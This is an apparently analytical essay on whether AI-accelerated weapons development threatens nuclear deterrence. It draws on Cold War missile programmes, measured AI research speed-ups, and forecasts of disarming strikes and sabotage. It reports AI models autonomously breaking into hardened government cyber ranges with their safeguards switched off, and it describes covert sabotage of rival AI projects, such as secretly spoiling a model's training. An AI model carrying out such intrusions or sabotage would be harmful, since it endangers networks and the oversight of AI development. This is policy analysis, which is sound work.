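Building more weapons was also much cheaper than war. The measures the Gaither panel proposed for America's retaliatory forces would have cost about $3.8 billion a year, a tenth of the defence budget. Powell describes a separate reason for war, which is that deterring a rival for ever would cost a country more than trying to remove the threat. None of these five surprises brought either superpower close to that point, although the Soviet economy was under growing strain by the 1980s.

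Five peaceful outcomes are still weak support for the model. If retaliation is as damaging as in the worked example, the model rules out preventive war however fast power shifts, so these cases cannot show whether speed matters. Leaders may also have held back because they thought a surprise nuclear attack was wrong, or because they doubted the forecasts. The two superpowers' decisions not to attack China's nuclear programme in the 1960s suggest that such concerns can restrain leaders even when the other country has few nuclear weapons or none.

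## Measurements of how far AI shortens weapons development

Whether a faster weapons development cycle leaves a rival exposed depends on which stages become shorter, and for whom. Measurements of how much AI speeds up development are much scarcer than predictions that it will cut the whole cycle from decades to years, and nearly all the measurements concern AI research or ordinary science, not weapons.

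### Development times before AI

The United States built its first long-range nuclear missiles much faster than it builds most major weapons today. The times in the table run from the decision to go ahead to the first operational unit.

| Weapon | Go-ahead | First in operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, the first American ICBM | March 1954 | September 1959 | 5.5 years |
| Polaris, a submarine missile | December 1956 | November 1960 | 3.9 years |
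| Minuteman I | February 1958 | February 1963 | 5 years |
| Minuteman III, the first missile with MIRVs | December 1965 | December 1970 | 5 years |
| Average major US programme in 2026 | – | – | over 12 years |

The dates for Atlas and Minuteman I come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964), and those for Minuteman III come from Medema's *Aug. 16 marks 50th anniversary of first Minuteman III launch*. The Polaris count starts in December 1956, when, according to Spaceline's *POLARIS A1 FACT SHEET*, the Navy gave up on a liquid-fuelled missile as too dangerous at sea. It ends with the first patrol, which Early (2010) describes in *Navy Commemorates 50th Anniversary Of First SSBN Deterrent Patrol*. Lehman's shorter figure of two years seems to cover only the submarine.

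The current average comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the latest yearly audit for Congress. The average covers the time from the start of a programme to the Pentagon's planned date for a first working capability. GAO expects the average to rise further, because several programmes are delaying important steps without changing their delivery dates.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how fast the early programmes were, because it sets four successful missiles against a portfolio that includes aircraft carriers and satellites. The early dates also mark small initial deployments. The Air Force declared Atlas operational with a single launch complex in California, and the first full squadron followed almost a year later. Even so, the early programmes took less than half as long, without AI.

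Much of the speed of Atlas's development came from better management. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, a compromise that Air Force officials reached in 1953 would have made the missile operational in 1965. Early in 1954 an expert committee advised that five or six years would be enough if the missile had priority, money and good management, and if the Air Force accepted lower performance. The Air Force followed this advice and had its missile more than five years ahead of the 1953 plan. Designers also saved time by simplifying the missile from five engines to three.

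In 1955 the defense secretary and the Air Force secretary limited approval of the Atlas missile programme's requirements to two committees, one in the defense secretary's office and one in the Air Force. Contractors designed and tested most of the missile's systems at the same time instead of one after another, a method called concurrency. This was risky. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the fifth Atlas in a row exploded six months before the missile was due to enter service.

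Developers also saved time by reusing existing designs and accepting modest first versions. Minuteman III, for example, was an upgraded Minuteman II. According to the U.S. Navy, the first Polaris had a range of 1,200 miles and a circular error probable (CEP) of two nautical miles, accurate enough to threaten cities but not to destroy silos. By 1964 a new version had doubled the range and cut the CEP to half a mile.

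According to the US Government Accountability Office, military programmes today fix their requirements years in advance and then struggle to meet them. The Pentagon has a faster route intended to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with several immature technologies. The Air Force spent over 13 years and $7 billion on another programme, a control system for navigation satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

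A country could therefore cut its development times by half or more without AI, so a short development time is poor evidence that AI sped up the work.

### What one faster stage does to the whole cycle

Weapons development includes research, design, simulation, physical testing, production and the training of crews. If the stages follow one another, the new length of the cycle is:

*t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + *t*₃/*s*₃ + …

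where each *t* is the normal length of a stage and each *s* is the factor by which AI speeds it up. The timing model's invented 12-year weapon needs six years before its first test, two years of testing and four years of deployment. Here the first six years stand for research, design and simulation, and the last four for production and training.

| What AI speeds up | Length of cycle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 years |
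| Research, design and simulation, 1.4 times | 10.3 years |
| Research, design and simulation, 2 times | 9 years |
| Research, design and simulation, 10 times | 6.6 years |
| The same, with physical testing 2 times faster | 5.6 years |
| Every stage, 4 times | 3 years |

Even with tenfold faster research and design, the weapon would take longer than Minuteman did in 1958. Speeding up those stages alone could not bring the cycle below six years. Blekhman makes the same point about laboratories in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the time.

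Overlapping the stages would shorten the time in every row of the table. It would also make the slowest physical work matter more, because designers who finish early would still have to wait for it.

### Research and design

The best-documented speed-up is in AI research itself. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work for eleven weeks at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

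Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

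Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, Google instead found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research and development, although AI was automating some components. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A company can thus automate much of its coding without speeding up development much overall.

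The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the two companies could differ and because METR's estimate rests on benchmark scores, while Google assessed the whole process. Google's position has also shifted slightly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview published in November.

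None of these figures measures weapons development. AI research is unusually easy to speed up with AI because most of its experiments run on computers, whereas a missile programme also has to dig silos and fire rockets. A doubling of speed in AI research is therefore probably nearer the upper end than the middle of the likely range for a missile programme today.

Other sciences provide a second comparison. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours would then do the same work in about 33, or about 1.2 times as fast. However, people are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them.

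In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a study of AI in scientific research that attracted wide attention. Its result appears stronger than the others but should be disregarded, because MIT later announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

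### Simulation and physical testing

The evidence that AI could simulate a new missile well enough to replace test flights is weak so far. *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, an article in Understanding AI, compared AI with the best existing numerical methods and found that AI's advantage usually disappeared, because earlier studies had often compared it with weaker ones. The comparison predates the models of 2026, which may do better.

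American weapons programmes are also poorly prepared to benefit. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a weapon that engineers keep matched to the real one. GAO found that few programmes had built one to the standard leading companies use, and few were testing a complete digital prototype.

Codreanu and colleagues found signs that the delay is moving to the testing stage. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the lab's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

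Physical testing can become faster, but mostly through better equipment. Blekhman cites Capable, a San Francisco company that announced a laboratory able to produce experimental data on an AI-designed drug in 24 hours. Of the six parts of its system, he counts only drug design as AI. Most of the others are physical work, such as making the compound and testing it in cells and mice.

Missiles are harder to test quickly. The Air Force launched 17 Minuteman IIIs from Florida between August 1968 and December 1970, or about one every seven weeks. Better software might help engineers learn more from each flight and so need fewer flights, but someone would still have to build each missile and prepare the range.

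### Production and training

Neither the AI companies' figures nor the survey of scientists covers production or training. The early missile programmes show how long these stages take when a government is in a hurry. The Navy needed seven and a half years to build its 41 Polaris submarines. The United States transferred the first squadron of Thor missiles, which had a shorter range than Atlas, to Britain's Royal Air Force in June 1959, and Britain announced in December that the missile was operational.

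Armed forces also have to learn to use what they receive. For *AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, who often regarded adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared an organisation that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

If the measured effects on AI research carried over fully to the first six years of the hypothetical weapon's development, speed-ups of 1.4 and 2 would shorten the whole cycle by 14% and 25%, while Google's finding implies no change. The evidence therefore supports a time saving of between zero and 25% for a large physical weapon. This range is extrapolated from another field and describes late 2026, when AI was improving quickly.

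Pruet and colleagues list when AI will speed up militarily important science as an unresolved question. Their example is undersea sensors, which could make missile submarines easier to find. If AI made progress in the field ten times faster from 2030, a century's worth of progress would occur by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment. The example shows how poorly a slow building programme would keep up with a fast-moving science. But it omits the steps between faster science and new military capabilities, since a navy would still have to test the sensors and install them across an ocean.

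### Reports from China

According to unconfirmed reports, Chinese defence scientists have used AI to cut parts of weapons development from years to months. To assess these reports, an outsider would need to know which weapon was involved, when the work started and finished, and which stage became shorter. If AI cut a two-year design task to two months, the claim could be true, but the weapon might arrive only 22 months sooner.

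The broader evidence that China moves quickly is also indirect. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that China combines advanced technology with fast deployment, partly because its government passes commercial AI to the armed forces through established channels. He acknowledges that he inferred this from visible signs, because outsiders cannot observe how Chinese military institutions work.

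In March 2026, a swarm of uncrewed boats carried out patrols and interceptions in an exercise off Zhuhai. The exercise showed that the boats can work together, but not how long they took to develop or whether AI helped to design them.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers much better evidence of short cycles. Ruzic describes a Ukrainian government programme, Brave1, that moves commercial drones, vision software and jamming equipment into combat within weeks. The Russian makers of the Lancet, a drone that explodes when it hits its target, respond within weeks when operators report a problem. Since 2022 they have given it better antennas, stronger warheads and clearer video.

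AI is now a component of some drones. Some Russian reconnaissance drones use it to detect and follow targets, and Ukraine's Bumblebee drones, which had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, use it to steer themselves through the final attack. AI could make these drones more effective without making their development any faster.

The war is a more convincing explanation for the speed. Volunteers can pay for equipment within days, developers work close to the units that use their products, and every flight is a test against a real enemy. People also accept failures and personal risks that they would reject in peacetime. Ruzic concludes that other countries could copy some of these methods but not reproduce the conditions without a comparable war.

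The drones are also a poor match for the missiles in the first table. Fitting a new antenna to a $30,000 drone upgrades a working product, whereas Minuteman's developers spent five years producing a new missile and its silos. A drone maker can also lose a hundred bad prototypes and learn from each. Nuclear weapons development has no counterpart to the fastest part of the Ukrainian cycle, because governments cannot test their nuclear missiles in combat.

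### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

AI should shorten development most where there is little to build. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps electronic messages secret and proves who sent them, requires building almost nothing. It is also the field where AI has come closest so far to causing a technological surprise.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and were designed to resist future quantum computers.

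The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government before telling anyone else, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

The first public warnings came on 2 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. One of the three, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

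Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, The Record, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes American officials and the companies working together to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the joint statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was imminent.

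The episode is good evidence that AI can produce a surprise, but it does not show how much time AI saved. Without the dates and methods, outsiders cannot tell how long the models took, how much the researchers contributed, or when people would have found the weaknesses without AI.

Unlike a missile, the discovery involved no test flight for a rival to detect, and an attack based on mathematics needs no factory. Turning a weakness into a working attack may still take considerable effort or computing power, which could be why officials saw no immediate danger. Defending against such an attack is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, though before the discovery they had expected to take several years. Organisations with older equipment will probably need longer.

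Others could find the weaknesses in the meantime. Two companies made such discoveries separately, and they noted in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Foreign governments do not know whether the weaknesses affect their own military communications, or whether the United States could exploit them. The US government's public call to replace the old cryptography should reassure them a little, because any government that replaces it reduces whatever advantage the United States has.

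### AI and cyber attacks

Cyber attacks also need little physical work, and researchers have tracked AI's progress in carrying them out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives them simulated computer networks to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended network.

By December, two OpenAI models had defeated the institute's hardest cyber range, according to its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The institute had hardened this network and had not planted any way in. Both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

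The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A military network would have defenders, and parts of it might not be connected to the internet. Even so, progress from the small network to the hardest one took eight months, which is very fast compared with any weapon in the first table.

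The capability is also likely to spread. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, models with this ability could be freely available by about the middle of 2027, just after Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their own cryptography.

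## Forecasts about AI drawn from the Cold War record

At the speeds measured so far, AI would cut the time needed to develop a large weapon by at most about a quarter, which is too little to upset deterrence. The more alarming forecasts assume much faster weapons development, and most also assume that one country gains a wide lead in AI. The Cold War record cannot establish whether that will happen, but it is more useful for judging the consequences that forecasters predict, because governments have faced sudden leads, hidden programmes and frightening estimates before.

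### A disarming strike

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large AI lead might be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering serious retaliation. It would have to do six things at once:

- keep the rival from launching on warning;
- find and destroy its submarines;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy its silos;
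- intercept any missiles that survive;
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale, a research fellow at an American think tank, thinks that cost has kept tracking mobile launchers and submarines and intercepting missiles out of reach, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford radar satellites to spot the launchers and submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Missiles fired on a low path from nearby submarines could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, leaving little time to launch on warning. Greater accuracy would allow much smaller warheads, which he estimates could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

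The forecast depends on the tenfold saving, which Pimpale supports with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development takes 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales take about 21%. Production takes the remaining 31 to 51%. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall by 68 to 80%. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

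Even a tenfold saving might not be enough. In Pimpale's illustration, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so a tenfold saving would only make them equal. He shows the defence winning with a $100,000 interceptor, a hundredfold saving. On the Congressional Budget Office's figures for Golden Dome, a tenfold saving would reduce the cost of stopping each additional missile from $72 billion to $7.2 billion, still far more than an ICBM costs.

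In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build these systems. He thinks an attack would be easiest in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most of their submarines in port. He writes that missile defence makes the scheme viable, and suggests putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. These conditions conflict, because a surprise attack requires secrecy and nobody could launch 100,000 interceptors unnoticed. Pimpale suggests disguising some orbital weapons, for example as data centres, but even a rival that only suspected this could send its launchers and submarines out on patrol.

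The attacker would also have to succeed at every task on its first attempt. If it had an independent 90% chance at each of the first four, it would have a 66% chance of completing them all. If it failed at any of them, it would have to rely on defences that had never faced a real attack.

The Cold War record gives more support to Pimpale's forecast of how governments would act before the technology was ready. He expects threatened countries to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. Both superpowers did these things when they feared their silos were vulnerable, even though American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy were much too high.

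### Sabotage of AI projects

A government that feared such a lead might try to stop its rival's AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give its owner dominance. Methods could range from secretly spoiling an AI model's training to physically damaging a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and hoped that fear of sabotage would deter anyone from seeking dominance.

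*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was RAND's first reply, and Mazarr restates its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to attack, because progress has no obvious threshold. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it. Each side would also watch the other so suspiciously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

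Mazarr also thinks MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. He argues that the prospect of mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on constant threats to strike first.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if no one recommended it, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates a new danger, but it does less to answer the practical objection about thresholds, since a threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it.

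The record gives some support to predictions of sabotage and very little to predictions of open attack. Governments have bombed nuclear facilities in countries that had no nuclear weapons, but neither superpower attacked the other's programmes to stop a new weapon. Covert action is easier to imagine. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that some attacks on AI projects would cost very little and that the victim might be unable to identify the attacker. He expects nuclear threats to discourage large attacks but not subtle or limited ones.

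Mueller also questions whether China would want to attack. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies make the discoveries, obtain the results by espionage, and concentrate on applying them. In that case, sabotage would destroy the research they hoped to copy.

### Submarines and faster science

A country could lose its second-strike capability without any rival planning a disarming strike, if scientific progress made weapons built to last for decades vulnerable. Pruet and colleagues give the example of undersea sensing that advances ten times as fast from 2030, and so reaches by 2040 the level otherwise expected in 2130. If the last of the American Columbia-class missile submarines retired in about 2080, sensing in 2040 would already be fifty years ahead of what its designers had expected it to face at the end of its life.

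The same reasoning works for smaller speed-ups. The fifty years of ordinary progress between 2030 and 2080 would take 50/*k* years if science moved *k* times as fast. The table includes an assumed ten more years for building the sensors and placing them across an ocean.

| Speed-up from 2030 | Science reaches the level expected for 2080 | Sensors in place | Service left for the last submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
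| None | 2080 | 2090 | None |
| 1.2 times | 2072 | 2082 | None |
| 2 times | 2055 | 2065 | 15 years |
| 10 times | 2035 | 2045 | 35 years |

If AI made research 1.2 times as fast, roughly the speed-up scientists now report in surveys, it would not threaten the submarine within its lifetime. At ten times the speed, installing the sensors would take twice as long as the research.

The table makes one pessimistic assumption, that the sensors expected for 2080 could find the submarine. One way to build such sensors would be with a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. Pruet and colleagues report that AI is beginning to help in the search for such materials, but as of February 2026 they knew of no confirmed breakthrough. Pimpale's satellites are also limited, because radar can detect a submarine's wake only in certain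 conditions, and lasers that might reach 200 metres down need clear weather.

The best Cold War precedent is the period between the 1960s and the 1980s when the United States successfully tracked Soviet submarines. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The American advantage lasted for years, partly because the Soviets were slow to respond, which suggests that a threatened navy may not adapt quickly. But the United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union still had missiles in silos and, later, mobile missiles.

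A navy can also adapt without replacing its submarines. Faster science would help it build better decoys and jammers, and the navy could change where its submarines patrol. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies.

### Why deterrence might hold

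Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in an interview that AI would not end nuclear deterrence (Rodriguez 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*). They accept that AI could make weapons easier to find. Analysts now have more satellite images than they can examine, and AI could pick out likely launchers and greatly shrink the area to search.

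But the threatened country has simple remedies. It can cover roads with netting, build decoys, drive its launchers faster or play recordings of submarine noise underwater. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker must be nearly certain of success, because a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

Destroying the enemy's leadership would not guarantee the attacker's safety either. British submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions in case Britain is destroyed. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was designed to set off retaliation if it detected that the leadership was gone. An attacker also could not test a computer attack on the real command network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war.

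Some strategists think that partial success would still be valuable. They argue that losing two cities is far less bad than losing twenty, so a country that could destroy 90% of a rival's weapons might make more credible threats. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics disagree, although this view has long influenced American policy. The crisis studies discussed earlier do not resolve the disagreement.

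Fearon explains why even an enormous economic or technological lead might bring limited political power. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country that cares more about the outcome can bid higher. North Korea, for example, deters a US invasion despite its tiny economy.

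These arguments are convincing about a planned attack in peacetime, but less reassuring about a crisis in which each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Fearon considers such a crisis the likelier danger. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also say their argument holds only if countries adapt at least as fast as AI creates new threats. If AI went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, they think there could be a dangerous period before rivals responded.

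### Overestimating what is hidden

American analysts overestimated Soviet missile numbers when they could see tests but not bases. A faster development cycle would probably make errors in estimates larger, because the estimates would go out of date sooner. If a rival's capability doubles every five years, a year-old estimate is about 13% too low. If it doubles every year, the same estimate is 50% too low. Analysts who correct for this by projecting the trend forward will overestimate the rival's capability when progress slows, as they did with Soviet missile modernisation in the 1970s.

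AI projects are also hard to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this objection to MAIM, which requires each country to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. Outsiders can test an AI model once a company releases it, as they did with DeepSeek's R1. But Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography with unreleased models, which no foreign government could have tested.

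The broader lesson is therefore that governments will probably make larger mistakes about hidden programmes, and that they may underestimate them as well as overestimate them. An overestimate can provoke an attack, while an underestimate can leave a country unprepared.

### Warning from tests and construction

In the 1960s and 1970s, flight tests and silo construction gave each superpower years of warning. Whether rivals would still get this warning in a compressed development cycle depends on how much has to be built for the new capability. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see a country filling the ocean with sensors or assembling a large missile defence, and could start on countermeasures. All the large projects in Pimpale's forecast would also require visible construction.

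Better software for analysing intelligence can suddenly make existing equipment more dangerous, without any launch, test or new building for a rival to see. Suppose a country photographs a rival's roads by satellite every hour, but its analysts can examine only a tenth of the pictures. AI that examined them all would give the country ten times as much useful surveillance from the same satellites.

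This lesson is therefore weaker than it was, and it mostly does not hold for pure software. Deterrence is affected less, because an attacker who had found the launchers would still need enough weapons to destroy them, and weapons take time to make. The danger is greatest when a country already has the weapons and lacks only the information to aim them.

### How long a lead lasts

The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States in testing an atomic bomb, and again in deploying MIRVed missiles. Pimpale estimates that the United States now leads China in AI by about seven months, though he thinks this could reverse. He allows two to five years for building a disarming force, so on these figures China would catch up in AI long before the force was ready.

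A short lead can still matter more when weapons are developed faster. Seven months is about 5% of a twelve-year weapons programme but 58% of a one-year one. A country seven months ahead in a one-year programme might field a new weapon before its rival had finished designing a response.

Pimpale thinks AI that helps develop better AI would widen the leader's advantage, and that governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies. Nuclear weapons had no comparable effect, because owning a hydrogen bomb did not make a country much better at physics. The Cold War lesson that leads soon disappear is therefore a weak guide to AI, although the present seven-month gap fits it well.

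A country with a military lead may also choose not to use it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four years as the only country with atomic bombs. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to moral and political restraint, which does not depend on how fast weapons develop.

### Cheap countermeasures

Soviet engineers found cheaper ways to defeat SDI than copying it, and Iraq protected its Scuds with decoys. If AI shortens the cycle of weapon and countermeasure, simple, cheap countermeasures should remain useful longer than expensive ones. Suppose a decoy launcher costs $100,000 and the attacker spends $10 million to destroy each target that looks like a launcher. If AI makes the attack ten times cheaper, the attacker still spends $1 million on each decoy, ten times what the defender paid.

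A new silo is more vulnerable to the same change. If it costs $50 million to build and $60 million to destroy, building it makes sense. If the cost of destroying it falls to $6 million, building more silos no longer makes sense, because the defender would spend far more on each one than the attacker would spend to destroy it. Pimpale's warning that the attacker could outspend the defender applies mainly to such measures.

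The example assumes that decoys fool the attacker. If AI could reliably tell decoys from launchers, the decoys would be worthless however little they cost. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign governments pictures for training such a system. But the RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that AI could improve deception too. Whether launchers can be found or hidden matters more to deterrence than the speed of weapons design, and the Scud hunt is too old to show which side would have the advantage now.

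Countermeasures can also have dangerous side effects. Launchers that drive faster are more likely to crash, and submarines that use their radios less are harder to control. If AI forces countries to adopt several such measures quickly, they will have less time to make each one safe.

### Time to find out that an alarm was false

American estimates of Soviet ICBMs were badly wrong for almost four years, from December 1957 to September 1961. Estimates of the SS-19's accuracy took even longer to correct. These mistakes influenced spending, but the governments involved did not have to decide whether to go to war before better evidence arrived.

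Faster weapons development weakens this lesson most. If a weapon takes three years to design and deploy, a correction that takes four years arrives a year too late. A government that waits for proof may not get it until the weapon is ready. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. They expect the weaker country to have a much stronger motive to attack if AI's abilities jump abruptly than if they improve gradually, which fits Powell's condition for preventive war.

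Mazarr expects leaders to have more time than this. He thinks that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and that discoveries will still take years to validate and turn into products. Mueller likewise expects AI to take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. The slow pace of weapons production supports both forecasts, but AI's rapid progress in cyber attacks does not.

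AI could also help analysts correct mistaken estimates faster. Once satellites had photographed the Soviet missile bases in 1961, analysts corrected the missile-gap estimate within about three months. If AI sped up the search for evidence as much as it sped up weapons development, leaders might still learn in time that an alarm was false.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Intelligence analysts could resolve the missile gap by counting launchers, but analysts today would learn much less from counting data centres, because the same chips can be used to run a shopping website or design a weapon. In the 2025 collection, Miles Brundage doubts that observers could distinguish civilian from military computing by signs visible from outside. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that inspectors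 would have to see a country's economic and military secrets to check an agreement.

The National Institute for Public Policy objects to treating AI as a class of weapons that countries can count and limit, describing it instead as a general-purpose capability that strengthens many activities. This is a good reason not to copy the SALT agreements for AI itself. But countries could still limit what AI helps them build, such as interceptors or radar satellites, which are much easier to count.

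Private companies also control much of the technology. American contractors built Cold War missiles too, but the government ordered them and was the only lawful customer. Pruet and colleagues compare about $140 billion of Pentagon spending on research and testing in 2025 with more than $100 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, a figure that excludes most of the much larger spending on data centres. Companies may therefore learn of a dangerous capability before their government does. Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government about the cryptographic weaknesses promptly, but a rival government cannot know how long a company would wait next time. Mueller adds that China might doubt whether Washington could control a very powerful system developed by an American company. Beijing would then have less reason to rely on an American promise of restraint, even a sincere one.

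The Cold War analogy may fail most seriously if several surprises arrive together. The five Cold War alarms were spread over 34 years, and each left some forces untouched. MIRVs, for example, threatened silos but left submarines relatively safe, which limited the danger. Pruet and colleagues note that AI models have tended to improve in many fields at once, so the first group to reach one important capability may be the first to reach many. In Pimpale's forecast, a single constellation of radar satellites would help find both submarines and mobile launchers. A country that relied on one as a backup for the other could lose both at once.

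Mazarr's expectation of uneven progress suggests the opposite. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, software and cyber attacks, and much less visibly in building ships or missiles. The parts of a nuclear force are therefore unlikely to all become vulnerable in the same year, but command networks could become vulnerable well before submarines.

Despite these differences, the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that Cold War writing on deterrence remains valuable if used with care, because no other strategic writing deals as fully with mutual vulnerability and escalation. Most of the useful ideas in this debate, including a secure ability to retaliate and the danger of reciprocal fear, come from that literature, though its numbers and timetables apply less well to AI.

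### Better detection and verification

AI could also help governments see each other's forces more clearly. In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that advanced AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. If satellites had taken the pictures, an AI system that searched every image for new silos might have ended the missile gap much sooner.

Brundage proposes a way to check what AI companies are doing without watching every program. A chip can carry out only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could compare a data centre's total capacity with the uses its owner can document. If the chips could have done 100 units of work and the owner can account for 97, at most 3 could have gone to secret projects. The method depends on knowing where all the advanced chips are. It would work better for the largest AI systems, which need enormous numbers of chips, than for small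 ones.

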